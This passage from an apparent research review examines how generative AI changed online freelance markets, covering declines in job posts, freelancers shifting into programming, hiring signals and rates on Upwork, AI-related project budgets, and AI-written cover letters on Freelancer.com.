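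Teutloff and colleagues compare job posts by the experience level the client asks for, which can be novice, intermediate or veteran. In the replaceable groups, posts fell at all three levels. In the groups where AI helps experts, only novice posts fell, by about 15%. These made up just 8% of posts in those groups, so the drop had little effect on the total.

That seems to conflict with experiments in which novices gained most from AI. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that both findings can hold because a company can give AI to its own junior staff, who then do the simple programming it used to send to a cheap freelancer. The experiments measured how much faster novices work, but a novice freelancer also needs a client. New freelancers on a platform have no ratings, so losing these small first jobs could also make it harder to win better ones later.

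### Where freelancers went

When job posts decline in one field, freelancers can leave the platform, bid on more of the remaining jobs or move to another field. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 people who had bid both before and after ChatGPT's release. They were under 7% of bidders in the two years studied but made 60% of the bids. Many of them shifted toward programming, where the average job paid about $345, compared with $239 elsewhere.

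Freelancers moved into programming even though job posts there were falling too. Liu and colleagues think ChatGPT made the move possible by writing code from plain instructions. The bidding data support this, since bids fell by only about 8% in programming, compared with about 21% in other exposed markets. As a result, bids per job rose by 22% in programming and 9% in the other exposed markets. Newcomers to the platform did not account for the difference, because programming attracted no more of them than other exposed fields did.

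The monthly earnings of freelancers who had bid only in exposed markets fell by 11.6% relative to those of freelancers who had bid only in less exposed ones. For those who stayed in exposed markets without moving into programming, the loss was 20.8%, or about $1,230 a year for someone with average earnings. Liu and colleagues note that 92% of the platform's freelancers come from developing economies, where $1,230 is nearly a fifth of average income. Those who moved into programming had no measurable loss and earned about 12% more per bid.

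The freelancers who moved into programming were mostly those already doing well, and they might have coped better than the others even without moving. Their experience is therefore poor evidence that a struggling translator should learn to code. Among freelancers with a perfect five-star average, the share of programming in their bids rose by 19%, compared with 5% for everyone else. A translator with no ratings who bid on programming jobs in 2023 would have competed with many other bidders.

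Yiu, Seamans and colleagues (2024) found in *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* that Upwork freelancers bid on fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and changed the mix of jobs they bid on. They moved to other fields or left the platform where clients posted fewer jobs, and tended to stay in their field but bid on lower-value jobs where more rivals arrived. In the published version, *Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, however, the main result on value is that the more exposed freelancers shifted toward higher-value contracts. The two versions measure exposure differently, so both results could be true, but it is safest to treat the direction as unsettled.

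Both versions find that highly skilled freelancers moved less, whereas Liu and colleagues found that they moved more. Part of the difference may come from who counts as skilled. On the platform that Liu and colleagues studied, three-quarters of freelancers had no reviews, and the study groups them as less skilled, along with anyone rated below five stars. It therefore mostly compares people who had found work on the platform with people who hadn't. Yiu and colleagues focus on people already established on Upwork. Their explanation is that someone with a strong record in one field gives up more by starting again in another.

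### Why the estimates of lost work differ

The table sets the main results side by side. For Hui and colleagues, it also gives the recalculated loss.

| Study | Platform and period | What they counted | Comparison group | Change in exposed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, July 2021 to July 2023 | Job posts | Manual-intensive work | −21% (image work −17%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Job posts | Less exposed markets | −20% |
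| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Job posts | Skill groups AI did not affect | −24% |
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | New jobs per freelancer | Other occupations | −2% as reported, roughly −11% to −14% recalculated |
| Qiao and colleagues | Unnamed, May 2022 to October 2023 | New jobs per freelancer | Construction designers | Translators −9%, web developers +6% |

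The gap probably exists because three teams counted job posts and two counted hires. Clients post many jobs without hiring anyone. For example, if posts in a field fall 20%, from 1,000 to 800, but clients fill 45% of them instead of 40%, hires fall only 10%, from 400 to 360.

Figures from Qiao and colleagues suggest this is not the main reason. They counted business writing jobs in two ways, using the same platform and comparison group. Jobs per freelancer fell by about 8%, but the total number of filled jobs in the field fell by 24%, so hires fell about as much as posts did in the other studies. The small numbers come from counting jobs per person, partly because of the months with no work and the people missing from the sample.

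Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their data leave out freelancers who had already closed their accounts. According to a review of research on AI and jobs by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, an earlier version of Liu and colleagues' work found that the number of active freelancers fell along with the number of jobs. When freelancers leave, those who stay share the remaining jobs, so their average loss understates the loss across the field. Counting job posts avoids this because the count doesn't depend on which freelancers remain.

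Freelancers who change fields also distort the per-person average. Suppose two fields, one exposed to AI and one not, each have 100 freelancers and 100 jobs a month, and AI cuts the exposed field to 80 jobs. If nobody moves, freelancers in the exposed field average 0.8 jobs and the others average 1, a gap of 20%. If ten people move to the other field, the 90 who stay share 80 jobs, or 0.89 each, and the 110 in the other field share 100 jobs, or 0.91 each, a gap of only 2%. Twenty jobs have still disappeared, but comparing the two groups shows almost none of the loss because both now bear it. The moves toward programming that Liu and colleagues found are smaller and less tidy, but they also shrink the measured gap.

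Counts of job posts can err the other way and overstate the loss. A client who no longer pays for blog posts may spend the money on a video editor. Suppose an exposed field and a comparison field each start with 100 job posts, the exposed field falls to 85, and clients use what they save to post ten more jobs in the comparison field. The comparison then gives a fall of 23% (85 against 110), although the exposed field lost only 15%. Such shifts could explain part of the 17% rise in unaffected posts that Teutloff and colleagues found. They also mention that a shortage of workers in the United States at the time may have led more companies to hire freelancers in every field.

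The choice of comparison group can change a result's sign, as it probably did for web developers. It also explains part of the low estimate from Hui and colleagues. They treated only writing-related occupations as exposed, so their comparison group probably includes translators and programmers, who most evidence suggests also lost work. Liu and colleagues set a much lower threshold for exposure and counted 917 of their 1,082 markets as exposed. That leaves a small comparison group that displaced freelancers could easily move into.

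Finally, the studies cover different lengths of time. Hui and colleagues had five months of data after ChatGPT's release, and the others had eight to ten. Clients needed time to try AI and trust it. Qiao and colleagues found that translators' losses grew from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in October. Liu and colleagues found that posts dropped by about 10% immediately and fell further each month. Bids fell gradually over the following months, presumably because freelancers took longer to notice that there was less to bid on. Losses were still growing when each of these datasets ended, so studies covering a shorter period should find smaller losses.

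The best overall estimate is that freelance work exposed to AI fell by roughly a fifth during 2023, with larger losses for writers and translators. Most of the evidence also points to a loss for programmers, but its size is less certain.

### Data after 2023

The latest of these datasets ends in October 2023, before AI agents came into wide use, so none of the estimates above can reflect clients handing whole jobs to an agent.

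Liu and colleagues say the early losses may have been the first half of a U-shaped path. Freelancers who learned new skills might win back work, clients might find that some jobs need a person, and the market could settle at a higher level than in 2023. The study covered too few months to tell.

Freelance writing showed little sign of recovery by 2025. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* compares Upwork posts in the first half of 2023 with those in the first half of 2025. Posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Because the comparison starts after ChatGPT's release, this fall comes on top of most of the losses that the earlier studies measured. Content writing's share of ChatGPT use in 2025 was also about three times its share of Upwork posts in 2023, so clients were likely doing the writing themselves. However, the comparison has no group unaffected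 by AI, and posts overall fell too, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from that of a weaker market or of clients moving to other platforms.

Records from a freelance platform also can't show what clients do after they leave. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses data on firms and finds that some replaced labor with AI at a twentieth of the cost or less, but it cautions that this isn't evidence about total demand for labor. A company that stops buying blog posts on Upwork may have hired an employee to run the AI, or a freelancer through a referral, and either would appear in these records as a lost job.

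## Platform records: hourly rates, project budgets and track records

Job counts show that clients are buying less of the work AI can do, but not how they choose freelancers for the remaining work or what they pay them. Siddiq and Zhang study whether clients on Upwork now give more weight to price and less to a freelancer's record. Researchers at OpenAI and Upwork have compared what clients offer for work that involves AI with what they offer for other work, and another team has made a similar comparison on the rival platform Freelancer.com.

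### From profiles to predicted hires

The 49,610 freelancers in Siddiq and Zhang's sample won 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. That averages about 2.2 per freelancer per quarter, although 52% of the individual quarterly counts are zero.

The researchers sort what a client can see on a profile into four groups. Self-presentation covers the title, description and skill tags. Credentials are education, past jobs and the portfolio. Reputation covers earlier Upwork contracts, with their ratings, comments and badges. Price is the posted hourly rate. The researchers call the first three groups signals of human capital, meaning the skills and experience that make a person productive.

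Most of a profile is text, so the researchers used a small language model to turn each of the first three groups into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This way, nobody had to decide in advance whether a particular degree or a phrase such as "ten years of legal translation" should count. As a check, they paired each freelancer with the person whose self-presentation was most similar. The two worked in the same broad field 57.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for random pairs.

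For each quarter, they then fit a model that uses these numbers to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins, and test it only on freelancers left out of the fitting. The model explains about a third of the variation. The rest depends on chance and on things missing from the data, such as cover letters and a freelancer's position in search results.

Siddiq and Zhang divide each prediction among the four groups using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. Suppose the average freelancer wins 2 contracts a quarter, and the model has only two groups, reputation and price. For one translator, it predicts 3.0 contracts from reputation alone, 2.4 from price alone and 3.6 from both. Reputation adds 1.0 when included first (from 2 to 3.0) and 1.2 when included after price (from 2.4 to 3.6), so its contribution is the average, 1.1. Price contributes 0.5 by the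 same method. Together they contribute 1.6, the difference between this translator's prediction and the average. The real calculation uses logarithms and needs 16 versions of the model, one for every combination of the four groups.

Finally, they use difference-in-differences to test whether the contributions changed more in exposed fields after ChatGPT's release. The table compares translation, the most exposed field, with a field that has no exposure, such as audio production.

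| Change in translation relative to an unexposed field | October 2022 to March 2026 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-presentation | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of credentials | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| The three human capital groups together | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

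Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients in exposed fields now rely less on a freelancer's record and more on price, and that this change is still growing. The 7.0% fall in contracts is much smaller than the fall of about a fifth in job posts. This is partly because Siddiq and Zhang, like Hui and colleagues, use a logarithmic scale, which understates losses when so many counts are zero. The last column is still useful because it covers a year in which clients could already use AI agents.

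### What the 7.8% measures

Each percentage in the table is a change in the predicted number of contracts, so 7.8% is the share of a translator's contracts that the three groups of human capital signals no longer add, compared with someone in an unexposed field. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary from the researchers' own business school, describes the figure more broadly, saying the signals are 7.8% less important for predicting who gets hired.

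The four contributions always add up to the prediction, so some of them have to fall when translators lose work, as Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge. A profile also reveals the person's field. If clients hired 10% fewer translators but chose among them exactly as before, the model would associate the word "translator" with fewer contracts. The contribution of self-presentation would then fall, even though clients cared about quality as much as before. Past job titles and old contract titles reveal the field as well, so the contributions of credentials and reputation would also fall. This explanation predicts an even fall across all three groups.

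The rise in the contribution of price is harder to explain this way, because an hourly rate is a much weaker clue to a person's field, so Siddiq and Zhang put most weight on it. But a contribution can be negative, and the table counts any upward move as a rise. Before ChatGPT, higher-priced freelancers on Upwork won more work than cheaper ones. If translators charge less than the average freelancer, their low rates would have reduced their predicted contracts. If that effect then shrank from −3% to −2%, the table would show a rise of one point, even though price mattered less than before. This remains possible because the researchers report only the changes in the contributions, not their starting levels.

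The researchers repeated the analysis with two other prediction models and another way of turning text into numbers, and got similar results. The findings therefore probably don't depend on one technical choice, but every version divides up predictions in the same way and so has the same weakness.

### Are freelancers becoming interchangeable?

Two other tests avoid much of this problem because they compare groups of freelancers directly. If AI commoditizes freelance work, as in the model by Fukui and colleagues, freelancers with strong track records should lose some of their lead in fields exposed to AI, and work should shift toward freelancers who charge less.

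Siddiq and Zhang first split the sample in half by how much each person's human capital signals had added to their predicted contracts before ChatGPT. Since then, the stronger half's lead has shrunk by 6.2% more in the most exposed field than in an unexposed one, and by 10.3% more in the last four quarters. They then split the sample by posted hourly rate. The more expensive half's lead shrank by an extra 3.2%, which could be due to chance, and by an extra 7.9% in the last four quarters. If clients had begun to treat a high rate as a sign of quality, that lead should have grown.

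The 7.9% is a narrowing of the gap between the cheaper and more expensive halves of freelancers, although UCLA Anderson Review describes it as an increase in the contracts that cheaper freelancers won. Cheaper translators may also have lost work, but less than expensive ones.

The first test probably overstates the narrowing, as Hui and colleagues' figures for top writers do, because the same percentage loss looks larger for a busy freelancer on this kind of scale. If AI took a tenth of everyone's work, the lead of someone who won 4 contracts a quarter over someone who won one every five quarters would seem to shrink by almost 7%, which is about the size of the measured effect. This matters a good deal here because the people with strong human capital signals were mostly the busy ones, but it matters less for the second test because expensive and cheap freelancers differed less in how much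 work they had.

The result could also be due to chance. The margins of error are calculated as if the 49,610 freelancers were separate pieces of evidence, but exposure varies only between 102 fields, and anything else that happened to translation, for example, affected all translators at once. To check this, Siddiq and Zhang shuffle the exposure scores among the fields 2,000 times and rerun the analysis each time. Over the whole period, the shuffled scores produced a narrowing or widening at least as large as the real one 35% of the time in the first test and 41% in the second. In the last four quarters, the figures were 17% and 12%.

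The evidence that freelancers are becoming interchangeable is weak for the period as a whole and suggestive for the latest year. Both gaps narrowed as much as in the real data in 4.4% of the shuffles for the whole period and 0.5% for the last four quarters, which the researchers find somewhat reassuring. But two unrelated results that each appear by luck one time in five will appear together one time in 25, which is about as often as the whole-period result.

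The data do not identify clients, so the shift toward price, if it is real, could come from a change in who is hiring rather than in how each client chooses. For example, if firms that paid for the best writers now employ their own, and clients who want low prices stay on Upwork, price will seem to matter more even though each remaining client chooses as before.

### Profiles and rates from a single month

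Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles once, in March 2026, so a translator who charged $40 an hour in 2021 and cut the rate to $25 in 2024 appears at $25 throughout. If the translator rewrote the profile description last year, the new version also appears throughout. Ratings and reviews are less of a problem because the researchers rebuilt them for each quarter from earlier contracts.

Freelancers' posted rates in 2026 have a correlation of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match) with what they actually charged on hourly contracts before ChatGPT. One person's actual rates typically vary by about $8 over time, while posted rates vary by about $46 between people. So freelancers who were expensive in 2022 were mostly still expensive in 2026.

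This supports the comparison of expensive with cheap freelancers, but it doesn't show that prices stayed steady. If every translator had cut their rate by a fifth, their ranking by price would be the same. The actual hourly rates could show whether prices fell more in exposed fields, but the researchers use them only for this check. A market can also become more sensitive to price for years before average prices change much.

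Changes in rates could distort the price test in either direction. A freelancer who lost work and then cut their rate counts as a cheap freelancer with little recent work, which would hide a shift toward cheaper freelancers. One who won more work by cutting their rate counts as having always been cheap, which would exaggerate the shift.

The exposure scores rate software developers at 0.053 and graphic designers at 0 because they measure what a language model can speed up on its own. Both groups are therefore at the nearly unexposed end of the comparison, although coding agents and image generators can now do a lot of their work. If clients have also become more price-conscious when hiring developers and designers, the estimates for translators are too small.

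### Larger budgets at nearly the same hourly rate

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a November 2026 paper by three researchers at OpenAI and three at Upwork, compares clients' AI-related job posts on Upwork with other posts, using data up to April 2026. The researchers use a language model to classify each post as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output.

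Fixed-price budgets were about 70% higher in AI-related postings than in other postings, and about 52% higher when comparing postings in the same field and month. For hourly jobs, the midpoint of the client's offered rate range was about 9% higher in AI-related postings, but only 1.5% higher within the same field and month. Freelancers hired by the hour recorded about 41% more hours in the first 90 days on AI-related work than on other work in the same field and month.

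Working 41% more hours at a 1.5% higher rate raises spending per contract by about 43%, which is not far from the 52% difference in fixed budgets. The simplest reading is that AI-related projects are larger and clients pay about the same per hour. If fixed-price projects differ in size as much as hourly ones do, a 52% larger budget for 41% more work means an effective hourly rate about 8% higher. This is a rough guess because Upwork has no records of hours on fixed-price contracts.

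A posted budget is the client's opening figure. It can change before the two sides sign a contract, and many posts never lead to a hire.

### What the controls can and cannot do

Controlling for the field and the month means comparing AI-related jobs with other jobs in the same field and month. Suppose clients offer $1,000 for an ordinary software job and $1,200 for an AI-related one, and $100 and $120 for writing jobs, a difference of 20% in both fields. If 80% of AI-related postings but only 20% of the others are for software, the average AI-related budget is $984 and the average of the rest is $280. The simple comparison then shows a difference of 251%, nearly all of it because more of the AI-related postings are for software, which pays more than writing. Comparing jobs within each field gives 20%. Controlling for the month also removes the effect of inflation and general market changes.

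Part of the drop from 70% to 52% may come from a difference in calculation rather than from differences between fields. The simple comparison uses ordinary averages, which a few very large projects can raise, while the adjusted one uses logarithms, which reduce their influence.

Jobs in the same field can still differ greatly after the controls are applied. Web development, for example, includes both a two-hour repair and a customer service chatbot that has to read a company's order records. The chatbot is more likely to count as AI-related, but it would need a larger budget even without that label. The adjusted figures also don't account for the client's size or the experience it asks for. The researchers call their comparisons descriptive and say they do not identify a causal effect.

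They suggest that AI makes it cheaper to try things out, so clients ask for more versions and more polish, and they compare this to the Jevons paradox. The figures fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if clients with big projects are more likely to ask for AI. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to follow the same clients before and after they started asking for AI, or find clients who started for reasons unrelated to the size of their projects. Freelancers paid by the hour may also have little reason to let AI shorten a job, which would raise the recorded hours without making the project any bigger.

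OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork takes a share of what clients spend, so both benefit if people believe that AI brings freelancers more work. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The subheading of *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's announcement, mentions the larger budgets but not the hourly rates. The full report does give the 1.5% figure for hourly rates. That figure is more believable than the budget result because it is awkward for Upwork, which had been advertising a large hourly premium for AI work for more than a year.

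### How the tasks in a project have changed

The same report sorts the work into more than 400 standard tasks and counts how many each posting includes. AI-related postings averaged 3.35 tasks and others 3.19. That 5% difference can't account for 41% more hours, so most of the extra work must come from harder or longer tasks.

The mix of AI-related jobs has changed more than their number. Chatbots and machine-learning models were the largest group of tasks in 2023, at 21.8%, but their share had fallen to 17.8% by 2025, while video production, social media campaigns, marketing automation and connecting AI models to other software had gained. AI-generated writing lost share even within AI-related work, presumably because clients could now produce it themselves. The work also became more varied. By the researchers' measure, it was as varied as 14.6 equally common tasks would be in early 2023,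 and as varied as 21.2 in late 2025.

AI-related posts also combine tasks in less common ways. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in these posts had appeared together in fewer than 200 posts before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. Almost all of these rare pairs join two tasks that clients had often requested separately. A typical project might combine AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics. The difference is partly due to the method, since posts are usually labeled AI-related because they contain an AI task, and few clients requested AI tasks before. But AI-related posts also have more rare pairs than other posts with the same number of tasks in the same field.

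A freelancer should therefore check what work a larger budget has to cover. If the client wants the video generated, edited and animated, the $1,520 project may replace three smaller jobs that specialists would have sold separately, and it may be poor pay for someone who is quick at only one of them.

Mobile app development's share of all Upwork posts, with or without AI, rose 2.3 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the share for video and animation rose 1.4 points. Web development's share fell 2.0 points and content writing's fell 0.6. A field's share can rise even when its number of posts falls.

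### AI-related postings on Freelancer.com

Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, collected 1.8 million posts and 52 million bids from Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024. They searched the posts for the names of AI tools and related terms, so their definition differs from Upwork's and probably misses clients who wanted AI but used other words. After ChatGPT's release, 1.7% of posts mentioned generative AI, and only 135 of nearly a million told freelancers not to use it.

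The median minimum budget of AI-related postings was 1.42 times that of other postings. Bids on them were 1.67 times as high, and each posting drew 1.88 times as many bids. The budget figure has no controls for field or month, and 69% of the AI-related postings were in IT and software, so it should be compared with the 70% from Upwork, even though it is closer to the 52%.

Among posts involving ChatGPT in the first 17 months after its release, 1,560 asked a freelancer to build it into software and 735 asked for content such as text. Minimum budgets for the software jobs averaged 3.8 times those for the content jobs, yet the median software job drew 23 bids, compared with 45 for content.

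Zhu and colleagues also estimate that ChatGPT's release added about 750 AI-related postings a day, although the actual number rose from about 15 a day to 29. The estimate is so large because they applied difference-in-differences to raw counts, which adds the fall of more than 700 ordinary posts a day to the gain of 14. They say that AI-related work made up for the decline in other posts, but by their own counts it replaced about 2% of it.

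### Upwork's claim of a 40% premium

Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* (2025) reports that freelancers doing AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour than those doing other work, and presents this as a benefit of AI. Upwork's *Future Workforce Index 2026* (2026) puts the premium at 34%. Both figures come from the same platform as the 1.5% figure.

The mix of fields could produce much of the gap. Suppose software developers earn $60 an hour and virtual assistants $20, whether or not the job involves AI. If developers work 55% of the AI-related hours and 25% of the other hours, and virtual assistants work the rest, AI-related work pays an average of $42 an hour, 40% more than the $30 average for other work.

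Differences between fields probably aren't the whole explanation, because the difference in posted hourly rates was only 9% even before the researchers adjusted for field. The posted rates also show what clients offer, with each post counted once, while Upwork's premium is based on what freelancers earn. Upwork does not explain how it calculated the average. If it counted every hour worked, long, expensive contracts would pull the average up. For example, a 400-hour contract at $100 an hour and a 10-hour contract at $20 an hour average $60 if each contract counts once, but $98 if each hour does.

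The freelancers differ too. On Freelancer.com, those who bid on AI-related postings had bid for jobs from about 490 clients on average, compared with 10 for everyone else, and had much better ratings. If the same is true on Upwork, many of the freelancers who do AI-related work there were already experienced and well paid. For a translator who wants to know what learning to use AI would add to their rate, the 1.5% is a better guide than the 40%, though even the 1.5% comes from comparing different jobs.

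Upwork also reports that freelancers whose work is at least a quarter coding now earn 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022. Axios repeated the figure in *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Upwork doesn't mention inflation, but US consumer prices rose by roughly 8% over that time, so the real gain was closer to 3%.

According to the newer index, freelancers started 90% more contracts in generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, but Upwork found that earnings per contract fell by 13%. Total earnings in that category therefore rose by about 65%. HRD's *Stop hiring AI operators. Start hiring AI orchestrators instead*, an interview with Upwork's head of research, reports that earnings fell by 28% for simple tasks, such as a first draft of a blog post, and rose by 45% for more complex work, such as building AI into a company's existing processes.

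If simple AI jobs make up a growing share of the total, the average premium can shrink without anyone cutting their rate. Upwork attributes the higher earnings from complex work to human judgment, but earnings can also rise because people work longer. In its joint report with OpenAI, nearly all of the extra money in hourly AI work came from extra hours.

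## AI-written bids and how clients choose whom to hire

Most bids come with a cover letter, the part of a bid that AI can write most easily. Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork data do not include these letters, but two teams of economists have used internal records from Freelancer.com to measure how much clients relied on cover letters before AI could write them, and how much that has changed.

### Why cover letters used to work

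In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that people can prove an ability others can't observe if they do something that less able people would find too hard to copy. His example was education, but a cover letter written for a specific job can work the same way.

Suppose a firm wants a booking page, and half of the programmers who bid are strong and half are weak. A strong programmer needs 10 minutes to read the post and write a letter explaining how to build the page. At $60 an hour, that costs $10. A weak programmer has to look everything up, which takes 40 minutes and costs $40. A tailored letter raises the chance of winning the job from 5% to 15%, and winning is worth $200 to either of them, so the letter is worth $20. The strong programmer writes it, and the weak one sends a generic one. The firm can conclude that anyone who sent a tailored letter is strong, even though it has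 no use for the letter itself.

If an AI tool lets anyone produce a tailored letter with $1 of their time, every bidder sends one. Half of the letters then come from strong programmers, the same share as among all bidders, so the letters don't help the firm identify them. Clients who notice this will give less weight to all letters, including those that freelancers still write themselves.

Strong programmers could try to stand out by sending a working mock-up instead. If a mock-up costs them $15 and a weak programmer $30, even with AI, it separates the two groups as the letter did, but strong programmers now spend $15 on each bid instead of $10. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows with a formal model that this extra effort can outweigh the time AI saves, even if clients still identify the stronger candidates perfectly.

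### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the post and understood the job. A letter almost identical to another from the same freelancer got no points for tailoring.

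Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher (about three points) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Bids averaged $149. For jobs posted from late March 2024, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped only as much as a $15 cut. The value of each point fell more steeply, from about $9 to $3, because scores now vary more.

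Freelancers took 1.5 minutes on average from opening a job post to sending a bid. Those who took longer wrote more tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, those that took the least time scored highest for tailoring instead.

Clients seem to have been right to trust letters less. Before ChatGPT, a letter score three points higher went with a 5 percentage point higher chance that the freelancer would finish with five stars. By 2024 there was no link. The later sample has only 1,659 hired freelancers, but that is enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. The average number of bids per job also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, so clients may be reading each letter less carefully, whoever wrote it.

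Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, could isolate the tool's effect better because only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans could use it. They compared 3,853 freelancers who had access with 14,395 who did not, using bids on web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Access raised tailoring by 19%, and freelancers whose letters had been least tailored gained the most.

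Access to the AI writing tool seemed to raise the chance that a client would start a private chat by about 5%, though this result is fragile. But across all bids, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a chat weakened by 52% after the tool launched, and the link between tailoring and getting hired disappeared. Clients could not see who had used the tool. The link between tailoring and chats weakened by 70% for letters written with it and by 36% for the others, so freelancers who wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of tailoring them. Clients who had hired in the previous three months discounted tailored letters more than those who hadn't.

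Freelancers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute. On average, 0.44% of AI-written letters won the job, and when the same freelancer spent 3.2 minutes longer on editing, the chance was 0.29 percentage points higher. Freelancers probably edit more when a job suits them, so editing may not be the cause. Even if it is, each extra job won would take more than 18 hours of additional editing, so sending the draft unedited may be sensible for the small jobs common on this platform.

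### Whom clients would hire without letters

Galdin and Silbert also estimated what would happen if clients could learn nothing from cover letters. They used data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market. In the model, freelancers choose a bid and how much effort to put into the letter, and clients weigh the bid, the letter and visible facts such as ratings and country. They then removed the letters from the model and let freelancers and clients adjust.

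In the simulation, clients hire the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The table groups freelancers by their cost of doing the job, including the other work they would give up.

| Change in how often clients hire them | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

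Able freelancers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily win on price once clients can no longer recognize their ability. The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103, and the share of posts that lead to a hire falls by 1.5%. Clients are about as well off as before, since they hire less able freelancers but pay less.

The simulation is an extreme case, because clients in 2024 still gave letters some weight. Its results also depend on how Galdin and Silbert define ability. They infer it from freelancers' bids and the effort they put into letters, not from the quality of their work. Freelancers who wrote careful letters therefore count as able, and removing letters is bound to hurt them.

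Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in hiring, completed jobs, bids or pay in the five months after the tool's launch. This doesn't contradict the simulation, because a 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to detect in such data.

### Whether evaluators can still spot an expert

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright tested evaluators' judgment. In 2023 they recruited 343 people to write pitches. Some applied for jobs in both data science and management consulting but had worked in only one of them. Others pitched business ideas in one industry they knew and one they didn't. Everyone wrote each pitch without ChatGPT, then used it to improve the pitch. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. The evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

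When writers had ChatGPT, evaluators were confidently right about 19% of the time, compared with 22% without it. Confidently right means giving a real expert at least an 80% chance of being an expert, or a novice at most a 20% chance. Evaluators were also confidently wrong slightly less often, because their guesses moved toward the middle. They rated the pitches about 4% higher but did not conclude that more of the writers were experts, and they found it harder to tell which ones were.

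Cowgill and colleagues estimate the loss of accuracy at 4–9%. The lower figure is the rise in evaluators' uncertainty, and the higher one is the rise in their errors on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to nearly perfect guesses. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be due to chance.

The evaluators had little accuracy to lose, since their average squared error was already about 0.30 without ChatGPT. Answering 50% every time would have given a lower error, 0.25. Short pitches were a poor guide to expertise even before AI, at least for these evaluators, who earned about $12 an hour and were not hiring anyone.

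### When better writing informs and when it conceals

An earlier experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023), seems to point the other way. It covered 480,948 people who joined a large online labor platform in June and July 2021. A random half got software that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and style while they wrote their profiles. They were 8% more likely than the rest to get hired in their first weeks, with a plausible range from 3% to 13%.

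Clients showed no sign of regret after hiring freelancers who had help with their writing. On a ten-point scale, they gave these freelancers an average private rating of 8.84, compared with 8.835 for the others. If good writing mainly signaled ability, the help should have led clients to hire weaker people and regret it. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped clients understand what people could do. The researchers could not tell how many of the extra hires came at the expense of other freelancers.

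According to the theory of Cowgill and colleagues, both results can be true, depending on whether the tool helps experts or novices more. Without AI, an expert's letter might score 6 and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, both score 7 and the client cannot tell them apart. If it adds 3 to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, the scores are 9 and 5, and the client can tell them apart more easily than before. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT helped novices slightly more on average. Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged these writers more accurately.

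Only 18% of the freelancers with approved profiles in the 2021 experiment came from English-speaking countries, and the software corrected their writing without adding anything about their skills. A client can learn little about an Egyptian web designer's ability from spelling mistakes in English, so removing them makes the relevant facts easier to see. Correcting a copywriter's grammar, however, hides evidence of the skill the client is paying for. A chatbot that explains in the bid how to build a booking page supplies the understanding that the client is trying to judge.

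Results for salaried jobs are similar. *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a newsletter article from SUFE, a university in Shanghai, describes two experiments by economists at Tilburg University. Recruiters from large Dutch companies judged letters written with and without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT letters were better but did not raise applicants' chances, because ChatGPT mostly polished the generic parts and the recruiters cared more about personal motivation.

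### Job posts that cost nothing to write

A detailed job post also signals that a client is serious about hiring, because writing one takes time and less serious clients are unlikely to bother. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) report an experiment in which an online labor platform offered randomly chosen clients a first draft written by AI. Those clients spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post the job, but they didn't make more hires. The extra posts came from clients who were less intent on hiring, and the AI-drafted posts were more generic and less informative.

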